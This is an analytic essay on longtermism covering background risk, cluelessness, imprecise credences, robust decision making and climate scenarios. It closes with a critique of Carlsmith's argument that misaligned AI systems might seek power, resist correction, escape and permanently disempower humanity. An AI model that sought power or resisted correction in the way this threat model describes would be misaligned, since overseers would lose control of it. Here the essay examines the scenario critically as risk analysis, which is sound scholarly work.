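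The answer is the same for any constant risk. At 1 per cent a century, the future is worth 99*v* before this century's risk is removed and 100*v* after. A higher risk gives people more danger to remove but also shortens the future they are protecting, and the two effects cancel exactly. In Tarsney's formula, counting in centuries, *p* and *r* are both 20 per cent, so *p* × *v* / *r* equals *v*. Removing a tenth of this century's risk gains a tenth of *v*.

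A tenth of a century of human life is still a great deal. If *v* stands for the lives of 10 billion people, a tenth of *v* is equivalent to a billion lives. On Thorstad's calculation, reducing existential risk could therefore still be worth the money, but its value is no longer the astronomical figure that was supposed to make longtermist projects thousands of times better than everything else.

The calculation assumes that later centuries are worth no more than this one. If their value grows in proportion to time, so that the tenth century is worth 10*v*, removing this century's 20 per cent risk gains 5*v*. If it grows with the cube of time, as in Tarsney's star-settling future, the gain is about 600*v*. Even this is far less than the trillions of lives in the original argument, because a civilisation facing a 20 per cent risk every century will probably not last long enough to settle many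 stars.

### If the danger passes

The usual reply is that we live in what the astronomer Carl Sagan called a time of perils. Humanity has recently acquired the power to destroy itself and hasn't yet learned to control that power. On this view, if humanity survives the next century or two, the risk will fall sharply and stay low, so anyone who helps it survive that period will have made a very long future possible.

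The table shows how much a person gains by removing this century's 20 per cent risk, depending on how long the danger lasts and how low the risk is afterwards.

| Length of the dangerous period | Gain if later risk is 0.1% a century | Gain if later risk is 1% a century |
|---|---|---|
| This century only | 200*v* | 20*v* |
| 10 centuries | 28*v* | 3.6*v* |
| 20 centuries | 3.9*v* | 1.3*v* |
| 50 centuries | 1.0*v* | 1.0*v* |

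The gain is very large only if the danger ends soon and the risk falls a long way. Even a fall from 20 per cent to 1 per cent would limit the gain to 20 centuries' value. Longtermists need evidence about what will make the risk fall, how soon it will fall and why no new danger will replace the old one.

Tarsney doubts that settling other planets would bring the safety some people expect, because it would protect us mainly from dangers that are already small, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes. It would do much less against AI or an engineered disease that could spread between settlements. He also points out that people a hundred years ago could not have imagined most of today's main dangers, so a plan for dealing with the known ones is only weak evidence that the total risk will fall.

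Others expect societies to spend more on safety as they get richer. Leopold Aschenbrenner modelled this in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2020) and found that existential risk can rise at first and then fall towards zero. This shows that the reply is coherent, but the result depends on assumptions about how well safety spending works, which nobody has been able to measure for existential risks.

A third possibility is that one powerful agent, perhaps an advanced AI system, takes control and keeps things as they are. Tarsney points out that if such a lock-in happened within a century, a longtermist would only have to predict the next few decades to influence the next million years. But the lock-in might not last, since even an AI system spread across a galaxy could gradually change its goals. The agent could also lock in a terrible outcome, so lock-in alone would not make the future worth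 protecting.

In the paper, Tarsney keeps *r* constant partly for simplicity and partly, as the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* explains, to err on the side of longtermism's critics. A supporter can also reply that she doesn't need to be sure the danger will pass. If she has a 10 per cent credence that the risk will drop to 0.1 per cent after this century, and otherwise expects it to stay at 20 per cent for ever, removing this century's risk gains about 21*v* in expectation. A 10 per cent credence is too high to be called Pascalian. But the evidence just described seems too thin to support 10 per cent rather than 1 per cent or 30 per cent. If she relies instead on a minute credence that humanity will become almost perfectly safe for a billion years, her argument again depends on fanaticism.

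### Whether a long future would be good

All these calculations treat *v* as positive. MacAskill defends this assumption in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) by arguing that people sometimes do good for its own sake but rarely do harm for its own sake. He infers that a wonderful future is much more likely than a horrific one.

The philosophers Persson and Savulescu, in *On the prospects of longtermism*, accept his point about motives but reject the inference. They argue that causing harm is much easier than doing good. Anyone with a car could drive into a crowd today and kill several people, but hardly anyone could save as many. A body or an ecosystem works only if many parts work together, so damage to one can ruin the whole. People who mean no harm therefore cause a lot of it by accident, or as a side effect of helping themselves and their families.

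They add that the worst suffering is more intense than the greatest pleasure, which MacAskill also believes, and that losses tend to last longer than gains. People need food, shelter and medicine every day to keep living well, but death is permanent without any further effort.

They go too far when they claim that no technology is as beneficial as weapons of mass destruction are harmful. Vaccination wiped out smallpox, which killed hundreds of millions of people in the 20th century, and fertiliser made with the Haber process feeds billions. But these benefits took many people decades of work, while a few leaders could start a nuclear war in an hour. Their claim is more convincing about speed and effort than about total good and harm.

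Even a modest asymmetry could make preventing extinction harmful in expectation. Suppose a good future has a 60 per cent chance and a value of 1, while a bad future has a 40 per cent chance. If the bad future is 1.4 times as bad as the good one is good, *v* is 0.6 − 0.56, or 0.04. At 1.5 times as bad, *v* is zero, and beyond that it is negative. Nobody knows these numbers, but a longtermist who takes the possible asymmetry seriously has a reason to spend more on improving the future and less on prolonging it.

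Persson and Savulescu also doubt that people can make longtermist values last. MacAskill thinks societies' values are sometimes open to change and then become fixed for centuries. They reply that concern for people thousands of years from now is too abstract to become a leading ideal worldwide, and note that MacAskill says he took a long time to accept longtermism. They think people will keep favouring those close to them unless something changes human motivation. They recommend moral enhancement, possibly by biological means, but this would be at least as hard to achieve as the reforms it is meant to support.

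Tarsney gives a related reason to prefer reducing extinction risk to reforming values or institutions. Later people can undo a reform, or might have made it a century later anyway, so the rate of cancelling events is probably higher for reforms. Preventing extinction is the most persistent difference a longtermist can make, but its value depends on how good the future will be, and attempts to improve that future are less likely to last.

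### How far longtermism reaches

In "Minimal and Expansive Longtermism", a chapter in *Essays on Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney (2025) distinguish a modest version of longtermism from a sweeping one. *Minimal longtermism* is what the standard arguments support if they succeed. It holds that reducing a few risks to the far future is extremely valuable at present, and that this determines what is best in a small number of choices. *Expansive longtermism* holds that there are many ways to improve the far future, that they determine what is best in nearly all choices, and that they will continue to do so even after people have spent large sums on them. Greaves and Tarsney don't decide which version is more plausible.

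Suppose a foundation has $1 million to give to any cause, and a city council has to decide whether to build a library or a swimming pool. The foundation can look worldwide for the project with the best long-term prospects, and its money may achieve a lot because few others fund such work. The council has only two options, and nobody knows which would be better for people in the year 10,000. Arguments about asteroids or pandemics can help the foundation decide where to give, but they don't help the council choose between a library and a pool.

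Spending also has diminishing returns. Once astronomers have found nearly all the large asteroids, spending another $1 million on the search reduces the risk much less than the first million did. Expansive longtermists have to claim that new opportunities almost as good as the old ones will keep appearing. Thorstad's doubts about shrinking effects, washing out and undiscovered options count heavily against that claim, but much less against the claim that a few good opportunities exist now.

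His argument about background risk, by contrast, applies even to the best opportunities. If the risk stays high for many centuries, asteroid detection and pandemic research may still be excellent value, but mostly because of the people they protect in the next few generations. A government could then fund both without accepting longtermism, and make decisions about schools and hospitals on the same grounds as before.

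## How to decide when no probability can be trusted

Calculations like Tarsney's need a probability for every outcome, so they can't help a city council choose between a library and a swimming pool. Tarsney acknowledges that he assumes precise probabilities and sets aside the worry that our evidence may not support any. If the evidence doesn't support any, the council is *clueless*, meaning it has no adequate grounds to judge whether the total long-run effects of one choice are better or worse than those of the other.

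### The bandit who spared a life

James Lenman gave the best-known example in *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000). Around 100 BC, in what is now southern Germany, a bandit called Richard kills everyone in a village except Angie, a pregnant woman he spares on a whim. Lenman asks us to suppose that Angie was a distant ancestor of Adolf Hitler. If so, Richard's kind act led to millions of deaths two thousand years later, which he could not have foreseen.

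Ordinary acts raise the same problem, because almost anything we do affects who is later born. Suppose you stop to help an old woman across the road. Greaves explains in *Cluelessness* that you will both be slightly late for the rest of the day and will slightly delay other people, some of whom are about to conceive a child. A delay of a few seconds changes which sperm fertilises the egg. The parents then have a different child, who does different things and has different descendants.

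The number of people affected grows with each generation, although some philosophers have hoped that such effects die away like ripples on a pond. The effects are also unlikely to cancel out exactly. If 10,000 later effects each add or subtract one unit of value at random, the total will on average be about 80 units from zero, and with a million effects, about 800. Greaves concludes that nobody can be much more than 50 per cent confident that helping the woman will turn out for the best.

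Lenman used this as an argument against consequentialism, the view that only an act's consequences make it right or wrong. In one version, from an MIT OpenCourseWare ethics handout (2009), consequentialism makes it almost impossible to tell whether Hitler acted wrongly in starting the Holocaust, because the Holocaust also changed who was born afterwards. Since anyone can tell that he did act wrongly, the argument goes, consequentialism is false. Greaves replies that the problem affects every plausible moral theory, because they all give consequences some weight.

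She solves this by distinguishing what will turn out best from what has the highest expected value. For every story in which helping the woman leads to a dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible story in which ignoring her does. Suppose helping her is worth 1 unit now, and the later effects are equally likely to be worth plus or minus a million. The expected value of helping is still 1, because the later effects cancel out. So you have a reason to help and no reason not to, even though you have no idea how things will turn out. Greaves calls this *simple cluelessness* and considers it harmless.

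The solution depends on a *principle of indifference*, under which we give two possibilities equal credence if we have no more reason to believe one than the other. Lenman rejects the principle, and in its general form it does lead to contradictions. Suppose somebody is about to take a book from a shelf you have never seen. Under the principle, the probability that the book is red is one half if the possibilities are "red" and "not red", but a quarter if they are red, blue, green and yellow. Greaves accepts that the general principle is false, but thinks some restricted version must be true, because statisticians rely on one when they interpret medical trials. *Consequentialism and the Principle of Indifference* (2004) similarly argues that we can't prove the principle but can't make rational decisions without it.

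A blog post with the same title as Lenman's paper, *Consequentialism and cluelessness*, claims that no such principle is needed. It argues that saving a child has an expected value of one life and that nobody has given an opposing reason. This seems too quick, since ignoring two unknown possibilities because neither has more support already means treating them as equal. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* rejects Greaves's distinction between harmless and troubling cases. The old woman is still a convincing example of a harmless case, because the two stories about her are symmetrical.

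### Reasons on both sides

Greaves thinks we face *complex cluelessness* when we have some reasons to expect one act to have much better long-run effects than another, other reasons to expect the reverse, and no clear way to weigh these reasons against each other. Her example is the Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for mosquito nets in poor countries.

*Maximal cluelessness* (Mogensen 2019) compares this charity with the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which arranges treats for seriously ill children. In 2013, for example, the foundation let a boy who had been treated for leukaemia spend a day in San Francisco as Batman's assistant. An average wish costs about $7,500. The other charity can save the life of a child under five for about $4,500, according to the charity evaluator GiveWell, so most people who want to do as much good as possible would choose it without hesitation.

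But saving children also affects the size of the population, and researchers disagree about how. Some studies find that when more children survive, births fall by a similar number, while others find that they fall by less. It is also unclear whether a larger population would be good. More people put more strain on the natural world, but they also produce more inventions, and their lives may be valuable in themselves. Foreign funding for health care might also make citizens less likely to demand care from their own governments.

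These effects could easily matter more than the child's life. Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley estimated that there are 100 trillion expected future people. On that estimate, a donation that saves one child does more harm than good if it raises the risk of extinction by more than 1 in 100 trillion. Nobody can say whether a donation for nets changes the risk by that much, or in which direction.

The principle of indifference doesn't help decide whether the world has too many people or too few. The arguments on the two sides aren't symmetrical, and Greaves points out that no sensible rule requires a credence of 0.5 whenever a debate is unresolved.

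### More than one probability

Some philosophers think that a rational person in this situation would have *imprecise credences*. She would have a set of probability functions instead of just one, and each function would consistently assign a probability to every proposition. For example, her functions might give rain tomorrow probabilities ranging from 0.3 to 0.5, and she would decline to say which number is right.

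Suppose a donation for nets saves one life for certain, and its later effects are equivalent to either saving or losing 1,000 more. If *p* is the probability that they are good, the expected value in lives is

1 + 1,000*p* − 1,000(1 − *p*) = 1 + 1,000(2*p* − 1)

At *p* = 0.6 this is 201, and at *p* = 0.4 it is −199. If a wish has an expected value of roughly zero on the same scale, a donor whose probabilities range from 0.4 to 0.6 will find that some of them favour the nets and others favour the wish.

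Mogensen applies the *maximality rule*, under which you should prefer one act to another only if it has the higher expected value on every probability function in your set. The donor therefore doesn't have to prefer either the nets or the wish. Having no preference is different from thinking them equally good. If she thought them equally good, saving a second life for the same money would make her prefer the nets. In this example, a second life only raises the lowest expected value from −199 to −198, so she still has no preference.

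Greaves thinks this helps to explain why such choices are so uncomfortable. In an old story, a donkey halfway between two identical bales of hay starves because it has no reason to prefer one. Most people would just pick a bale, but they find it much harder to choose when one option may be far better than the other and they can't tell which. A rule that merely permits both acts doesn't seem to explain this difference. Greaves finds it more promising to say that there is no fact of the matter about whether either act is permissible, though she admits that the discomfort may have some other source.

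Mogensen doubts that a clueless donor has to prefer projects aimed at the far future, because nobody has good evidence that they work and nobody will be able to observe their long-run results. He is inclined to believe that the usual rankings of charities are correct, and doesn't conclude that granting wishes is as good as distributing bed nets. But he can't find a decision theory that supports these rankings, takes the long term seriously and doesn't understate our uncertainty. He admits that he can't prove that a reasonable person's probabilities must be so spread out, and relies largely on intuition.

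A good objection arises once the donor has more than two options. If she thinks nets may do harm by increasing the population, then on the probabilities that make nets harmful, a family planning charity should do more good than granting a wish. On every probability function, some option might do better than the wish, even if no single option does better on all of them. A stricter rule, which permits only acts that are best on at least one function in the set, would then forbid granting the wish. Mogensen considers this possibility but is unsure that suitable alternatives exist, since many sensible-looking projects have achieved nothing or made matters worse.

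### Best guesses and rules of thumb

The simplest reply is that a rational person must settle on one probability, however little evidence she has. Adam Elga supports this with an example that Mogensen discusses. Suppose your credences in rain tomorrow range from 0.1 to 0.8, and somebody offers you two bets in turn. The first pays $15 if it stays dry and costs $10 if it rains. The second pays $15 if it rains and costs $10 if it stays dry. Taking both guarantees a gain of $5. But the first bet has a negative expected value if the probability of rain is above 0.6, and the second does if it is below 0.4, so the maximality rule lets you refuse both.

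You can avoid this by planning ahead and always choosing the act whose lowest expected value is highest. Mogensen objects that this rule forces people to act as if the most pessimistic estimate were correct. You could also keep the maximality rule and judge the two bets together, which means accepting that a series of individually reasonable choices can be unreasonable as a whole.

Elga's example is a fair warning about imprecise credences, but it doesn't make a guess more trustworthy. In the charity example, a donor with a precise *p* of 0.501 expects the nets to save three lives, and one with 0.499 expects them to cause one death. Both donors are consistent, but both let the third decimal place of a guess decide. *Should you go with your best guess?* argues that rationality doesn't require a precise estimate when the available information doesn't support one. Lewis (2023), in *Complex cluelessness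 as credal fragility*, treats the donor's credence as fragile, meaning that she has a best guess but a little more evidence or thought could easily change it. That gives her a reason to do more research before choosing, if she could learn anything about such distant effects. Trammell (2019), in *Simplifying cluelessness*, offers a formal account that doesn't use imprecise credences, and still concludes that orthodox decision theory can't handle the problem.

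Greaves notes that people are in much the same position when they choose a degree or decide whether to have children, and governments are too when they consider going to war. Most people aren't paralysed by such decisions, and she suggests that donors may be wrong to find theirs so much worse.

David Thorstad and Andreas Mogensen develop a related idea in *Heuristics for Clueless Agents* (2020). They distinguish choosing the best act from choosing reasonably. Someone with limited time and information can reasonably use a simple rule that ignores most long-run effects, such as "give to the charity with the best measured results". Ignoring information can even improve decisions when it is mostly noise. For example, an investor who splits her money equally between several funds sometimes does better than one who calculates the ideal shares from a few years of unreliable data.

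This is a good defence of ordinary decisions, and it would let the council choose between its library and its pool. But it is less useful to someone whose whole aim is to improve the distant future, because investors can check how well their rules have worked, while nobody can do this for effects 10,000 years away.

Another reply is to look for acts that do good on every reasonable view. This is safe but very demanding. In the charity example, the donation would have to save more than 200 lives for certain to have a positive expected value at *p* = 0.4. A single pessimistic view can rule out almost any act, so the result depends heavily on who decides which views are reasonable.

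### Robust decision making

Planners at RAND relaxed this demand. In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes looked for policies that do reasonably well, compared with the alternatives, in a wide range of plausible futures. They were addressing *deep uncertainty*, in which the people involved don't know, or can't agree on, the right model or the probabilities to put into it.

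Analysts usually choose the probabilities first and then calculate which policy is best. In *robust decision making*, they begin with several candidate policies and use a computer to test each one under hundreds or thousands of assumptions. They look for the conditions under which each policy fails, revise the policies to cope with those conditions, and test them again. They consider probabilities late, if at all, by asking how likely the remaining failures would have to be for a different policy to be better.

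Lempert and colleagues tried this on how to keep the world economy growing through the 21st century without ruining the environment. The fixed policies they tested, such as carrying on as before or starting a crash programme, did badly in many futures. They got better results from a policy that set a target for reducing pollution and relaxed it if the cost turned out too high.

Lempert and David Groves later used the method with a water agency in Southern California. They found that its existing plan failed mainly when a drier climate coincided with a fall in imported water and less rain soaking into the ground than expected. Without knowing how likely that combination was, the agency could save and recycle more water immediately, watch for signs of trouble, and hold more expensive measures in reserve.

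### A regret table

The *regret* of a plan in a given future is how much less it achieves than the best available plan would have achieved in that future. Suppose a coastal town can spend its money on a new harbour (plan A), on a high sea wall (plan B), or on a smaller harbour and a low wall that it can raise later (plan C). The first three columns of figures show the net benefit of each plan, in tens of millions of pounds.

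| Plan | Sea rises slowly | Sea rises moderately | Sea rises fast | Regret in each future | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 | 0 | 0, 2, 8 | 8 |
| B | 3 | 4 | 8 | 7, 0, 0 | 7 |
| C | 7 | 3 | 6 | 3, 1, 2 | 3 |

If the sea rises fast, for instance, the best plan achieves 8 and plan A achieves 0, so plan A's regret is 8. A town that wants to minimize its largest possible regret will choose plan C, although C isn't the best plan in any of the three futures.

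Now suppose scientists are confident that the probabilities are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. The expected value of plan A is then 0.8 × 10 + 0.1 × 2 + 0.1 × 0, or 8.2, compared with 3.6 for plan B and 6.5 for plan C. By choosing C, the town would ignore good evidence and give up £17 million on average.

The town often needs to know less than this. If moderate and fast rises are equally likely, plan A has the highest expected value when the chance of a slow rise is above 54 per cent, plan B when it is below 27 per cent, and plan C in between. Experts who disagree about whether the chance is 35 or 50 per cent can still both recommend plan C.

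### Who chooses the futures

Somebody still has to decide which futures go into the table. If the town's engineers leave out a fast rise because they think it too far-fetched, plan A has a largest regret of 2 and beats plan C, whose largest regret is 3. Leaving a future out in effect gives it a probability of zero, even if the analyst claims not to use probabilities.

The result also depends on which plans are considered. Suppose someone proposes a tidal power scheme that would be worth 12 if the sea rises moderately and nothing otherwise. Its largest regret is 10, so the town won't choose it. But adding it raises every other plan's regret under a moderate rise, and plan B now beats plan C, with a largest regret of 8 against 9. It seems absurd that a rejected scheme should change the choice between two others. Comparing expected values avoids this problem. So does counting the futures in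 which each plan meets a fixed standard, though somebody has to set that standard.

The table also contains value judgements. If the benefits under a fast rise go mostly to people not yet born, and the council counts them at a quarter of their full value, plan A again has the smallest maximum regret. Computer models can test thousands of futures, but the council still has to decide how much weight to give future generations.

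Robust decision making is therefore only a partial answer to cluelessness. It works for harbours because engineers can say roughly what each plan would do in each future, but nobody can say this about the effects of mosquito nets over a million years. Both this method and the programme of watching and adapting that Crow and Sarewitz recommended also depend on people noticing when a plan is failing and having time to change it.

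### Probabilities for climate scenarios

Climate researchers have argued for more than twenty years about whether to attach probabilities to their scenarios. In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, published 40 scenarios of greenhouse gas emissions up to 2100. The scenarios differed in population, economic growth and technology, and the panel declined to say which were more likely. The following year it used such scenarios to project warming of 1.4 to 5.8 °C between 1990 and 2100.

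The climatologist Stephen Schneider objected in *Nature* in 2001 that policymakers need to know how likely the dangerous outcomes are. If experts won't tell them, they will have to guess and may guess badly. Treating every temperature in the range as equally likely gives a 30 per cent chance of more than 4.5 °C, while assuming that the probability peaks in the middle and falls steadily to zero at either end gives 17 per cent.

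Arnulf Grübler and Nebojša Nakićenović, who had worked on the scenarios, replied that probabilities from the natural sciences don't suit social questions. Physicists can repeat measurements, but emissions depend on choices that people haven't yet made and that the forecast may influence. If a government hears that high emissions are likely and closes its coal power stations, the forecast becomes less likely to come true.

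Tom Wigley and Sarah Raper calculated probabilities anyway, also in 2001. They treated the scenarios as equally likely and found a 90 per cent chance of warming between 1.7 and 4.9 °C. This has the same problem as the books on the shelf. If the scenario writers had included ten more versions of a coal-heavy future, the calculated probability of high temperatures would have risen, even though nobody had learned anything new about future coal use.

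The argument came back over RCP8.5, a later scenario with very high emissions. Many researchers called it "business as usual", so readers took it to be what would happen without new policies. Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters argued in *Nature* in 2020 that this was misleading, because the scenario required coal use to rise about fivefold by the end of the century. They wanted researchers to say how likely their scenarios were. Christopher Schwalm and colleagues defended RCP8.5 the same year by showing that total emissions since 2005 had followed it closely. But the main scenarios had hardly diverged by 2020, so this match was weak evidence about 2100, as a similar match had been for *The Limits to Growth*.

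In its 2021 report the IPCC still gave no numerical probabilities for its scenarios, but it noted that the likelihood of the highest-emission ones was considered low because of recent changes in the energy sector. Schneider was right that people will supply probabilities if experts don't, and they were likely to supply a high one for a scenario labelled "business as usual". But a precise figure for emissions in 2100 would be mostly a guess about politics, as Grübler and Nakićenović argued. A rough statement that one scenario is much less likely than another seems a sensible compromise, because it avoids both problems.

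Planners need such probabilities less when they can change their plans later. The Environment Agency's plan for protecting London from the Thames relies on existing defences at first. Officials monitor the sea level and other signs, and will decide later on larger works, possibly including a new barrier. They don't yet need a probability for the sea level in 2100, as long as they leave enough time to build. A government deciding how fast to cut emissions has less freedom to wait.

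### Longtermists who act like everyone else

Amanda Askell and Sven Neth argue in "Longtermist Myopia" (2025), a chapter in the volume edited by Greaves and colleagues, that people who care about the distant future may still have good reason to act mostly for the near future. *Talking about longtermism isn't very important*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, summarises their reasons. The effects of our actions may fade over time, which they call *causal diffusion*, and may also become harder to predict, which they call *epistemic diffusion*. There are also many plausible arguments for giving less weight to later events, and a person who is unsure about these arguments should discount the future a little.

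Epistemic diffusion is the most convincing of these, and the post also rates it the strongest. The post gives less weight to causal diffusion because, if we live at an unusually important time, some actions, such as steering the development of powerful AI, might have lasting effects.

The argument about discounting depends on how people combine the moral views they are unsure about. Suppose a longtermist has a 90 per cent credence that the right discount rate is zero and a 10 per cent credence that it is 1 per cent a year. If she averages the rates, she will discount by 0.1 per cent a year, and a life in 10,000 years will count for about a 22,000th of a life today. If she instead averages the weights that the two views give to that life, it will count for about nine tenths of a life today. Uncertainty about discounting therefore makes her short-sighted only if she averages the rates, and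 it isn't obvious why she should. The post argues instead that, since nearly everyone else discounts the future, a longtermist can bring society closer to the right balance by not discounting it at all.

Like Shulman and Thornley, the post's author thinks the danger to people now alive is reason enough to work on preventing catastrophes. Commenters disagreed about the cost. One gave $9,000 as an optimistic estimate for saving a present person's life by reducing existential risk, about twice the cost of saving a life from malaria. Another assumed that $26 billion would cut the risk by one percentage point, which works out at $325 for each of the 80 million lives saved in expectation. The first commenter accepted that all such figures are partly guesswork.

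## Arguments about technologies that do not yet exist

Guesses about the cost of saving a life by reducing existential risk depend mostly on technologies that nobody has built. Ord estimates that AI and engineered diseases account for most of the existential risk this century, and the AI systems he worries about are far more capable than any that existed when he wrote. Some philosophers think ethicists should not debate what to do about a technology until there is good reason to expect it.

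### From "if" to "then"

In *If and Then* (2007), the philosopher Alfred Nordmann complains that in debates over nanotechnology and human enhancement, "an imagined future overwhelms the present". He notices that writers begin by supposing that a technology might become possible, and a few lines later tell readers what they must do about it now.

Nordmann's clearest example concerns ageing. If doctors could stop people from growing old, we would have to ask whether withholding the treatment amounted to killing. Nordmann does not dispute this. But people easily move from this to a much worse claim, that anyone who doubts the research today is an accomplice to murder, without first arguing that the research is likely to succeed.

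Nordmann thinks this does harm because people have limited attention for ethical questions. While ethicists debated machines that might one day read thoughts, surgeons were already implanting electrodes that relieve severe depression at the flick of a switch, which he thinks needed the attention more. He accepts some concern about the future, as in the debate over global warming, where he says people first satisfied themselves that the trend was real and then asked how to slow it.

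Nordmann also distrusts extrapolation. According to the minutes of one workshop, paralysed patients could send a computer 2 bits a minute in 2002 and 40 bits a minute, or about five letters, in 2006. The minutes suggested that if progress continued at a similar rate, patients might communicate at about the speed of natural speech by 2020. Nordmann replied that no existing trend led from spelling out letters through concentration to transmitting thoughts.

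The workshop's date was too early, but in 2023 two American teams reported brain implants that let paralysed people produce 62 and 78 words a minute, almost half the usual speed of conversation. These implants detect attempts to speak, not thoughts, so Nordmann's distinction still holds. Even so, a regulator who expected fast implants by 2020 would have been better prepared for them than one who dismissed the idea.

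Nordmann criticized Bostrom more harshly. Bostrom had written in 2006 that anyone who pictures 2050 without human-level AI is making a big assumption that could prove false, so people should consider the alternative. Nordmann compared this to the argument of creationists who want equal treatment because biologists can't prove evolution absolutely. But Bostrom was only asking people to consider a possibility, which can be worth doing even if its probability is well below 50%. His request looks modest now that AI has progressed faster than panels of forecasters expected.

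### Roache's reply

The philosopher Rebecca Roache answered Nordmann in 2008. King, Whitaker and Jones reconstruct her argument in *Speculative Ethics*. Some speculative possibilities would be very harmful or very beneficial if they came about. We ought to work out which are which, so that we can avoid the harmful ones and pursue the beneficial ones, and this takes ethical judgement. So we ought to give ethical thought to speculative possibilities. If ethicists waited for each technology to arrive, scientists would have to develop it without moral guidance.

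Roache also points out that people act on small chances when enough is at stake. They send rescuers to look for a child lost in a cave even if the rescuers will probably not find her alive. King and colleagues change the example so that several children are lost in different caves and there are too few rescuers to search them all. The rescuers should start where they are most likely to succeed. That seems right if each cave holds one child. But if one cave held 100 children, a 5 per cent chance of saving them all would save more children in expectation than a 90 per cent chance of saving one child elsewhere.

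King and colleagues object that Roache's argument, taken literally, would require ethicists to consider every possibility, however unlikely, and the possibilities are endless. They accept that speculation has a place, but would usually give priority to problems that already exist or soon will.

One of King and colleagues' own examples suggests that speculation can be useful even when the forecast behind it is wrong. The Human Genome Project spent 5 per cent of its budget on ethical, legal and social questions, such as whether employers and insurers should see people's genetic data. Its leader, Francis Collins, speculated in 1999 that by 2010 doctors would use a battery of genetic tests to choose preventive drugs for a healthy 23-year-old. Medicine was still far from that in 2010, but King and colleagues think the early work helped people to write suitable guidelines and laws. Diane Michelfelder,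 in *Dirty Hands, Speculative Minds, and Smart Machines*, adds that speculation can raise questions and reveal values that people would otherwise miss.

Roache concluded that it doesn't much matter whether an issue is speculative, and that people should put their effort where it will do the most good. Nordmann could accept this and still think that work on most speculative issues would do less good than work on other issues. They would then disagree about how likely particular technologies are, which people can try to estimate.

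### Whether a probability repairs the slide

Suppose a £1 billion research programme would save 10 million lives if it succeeded in slowing ageing. With a 1 in 100 chance of success, it would save 100,000 lives in expectation, at £10,000 each, which makes it a serious rival to ordinary medical research. With a 1 in 100,000 chance, it would save 100 lives in expectation, at £10 million each, and opposing it would not make anyone complicit in the deaths it might have prevented. Anyone who claims that we have a duty to pay for the programme therefore has to defend an estimate of its chance of success.

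This doesn't help when the stakes are so large that any probability, however small, would justify action, as with Bostrom's mugger. Someone who would demand action just as firmly at a one in ten billion chance of disaster as at one in a billion has stated the "if", but it makes no difference to what they recommend. The number may also be a guess that nobody knows how to criticise, as Narayanan and Kapoor complained.

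So a probability corrects the slide Nordmann describes if its author gives reasons that other people can dispute and if a lower figure could change the conclusion. One of the more serious attempts to meet the first condition is an argument that AI systems might take power from humanity.

### Carlsmith's six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, written for Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2021) worries that if people build highly capable AI systems whose objectives differ from what their makers intended, the systems may try to gain and keep power, because power is useful for almost any objective. Contamination from a nuclear accident is hard to clean up, but these systems might also resist people's attempts to fix the problem.

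He has in mind systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, and they understand what gaining power over people would let them do. The table lists his premises, which all concern the period up to 2070, and the probability he gives each one, assuming the earlier ones are true.

| Premise | Probability | Running product |
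|---|---|---|
| Possibility: people can build such systems at a reasonable cost | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives: there are strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 52% |
| Alignment difficulty: it is much harder to build systems that never seek power in unintended ways than ones that do but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Power-seeking: some systems in use seek power in ways that do great damage, say over $1 trillion in total | 65% | 14% |
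| Disempowerment: this grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe: the loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith therefore put the risk at about 5 per cent. In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10 per cent. He called the original figure highly unstable and said he mainly hoped to help people argue productively.

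The list helps a critic who thinks 5 per cent is absurd to identify the premise they think is wrong. Carlsmith also chose a date that he and many of his readers could expect to live to see, which is unusual among claims about existential risk. But the figure in the last line of the table looks more precise than any of the inputs used to calculate it.

### What the multiplication can hide

Small changes in the premises make a large difference to the total. If each of the first five probabilities were 10 percentage points higher, the product would be 12 per cent, almost seven times the 1.8 per cent it would be if each were 10 points lower. Yet few people could say why they put the chance that alignment is very difficult at 40 per cent rather than 30 or 50. Shifts of that size could also account for a revision like the one Carlsmith made in 2022.

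Multiplying the probabilities of an argument's premises can give too low an answer when the premises are linked. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be easy or hard, and three later steps towards disaster each have a 10 per cent chance if it is easy and an 80 per cent chance if it is hard. Each step then has a 45 per cent chance on average, and multiplying the averages gives 9 per cent. The correct answer is 26 per cent, because the steps tend to happen together.

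Carlsmith's formula allows for this, since he asks how likely each premise is *given* the ones before it. But these conditional estimates are hard to make. To estimate the chance of permanent disempowerment, he has to imagine a world in which AI systems have already done a trillion dollars' worth of damage by seeking power. Such a world probably has very capable systems and poor safeguards, so a reader who thinks about today's world instead will give too low a number.

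The forecaster Nate Silver made a mistake of this kind in August 2015. He listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination, gave him a 50 per cent chance at each and multiplied these to get 2 per cent. The flaw in the method was visible even before Trump won the nomination. A candidate who survives three stages has shown that he is stronger than people thought, so he is more likely to survive the fourth.

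Multiplying the premises' probabilities also gives the chance of only one route to disaster. A small group of people might use AI to seize power, or a system might escape before anyone decided to use it. If other routes together had a 3 per cent chance and were independent of this one, the total would be about 8 per cent. Carlsmith accepted that his figure should be a little higher to include power-seeking that didn't fit all six premises.

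The result also depends on which outcome is broken into steps. Someone could instead list five things that must go right for humanity to stay in control, give each an 80 per cent chance and conclude that disaster is 67 per cent likely. A long list of required steps makes any outcome look improbable. Still, people often find a detailed story more believable than they should, and splitting it into steps corrects for that. It seems best to apply Carlsmith's method both to disaster and to humanity staying in control, and to worry if the two answers don't agree.

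### How far ahead a trend can reach

Critics have attacked each part of the argument. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) bears most on Carlsmith's premise about possibility, because it concerns whether AI will transform society at all. Fisher and Severini think people who expect a transformation rely less on technical knowledge than on beliefs about history, especially the belief that technology keeps improving exponentially. In 1909, for example, the historian Henry Adams, who had begun by extrapolating the growth of coal output, predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

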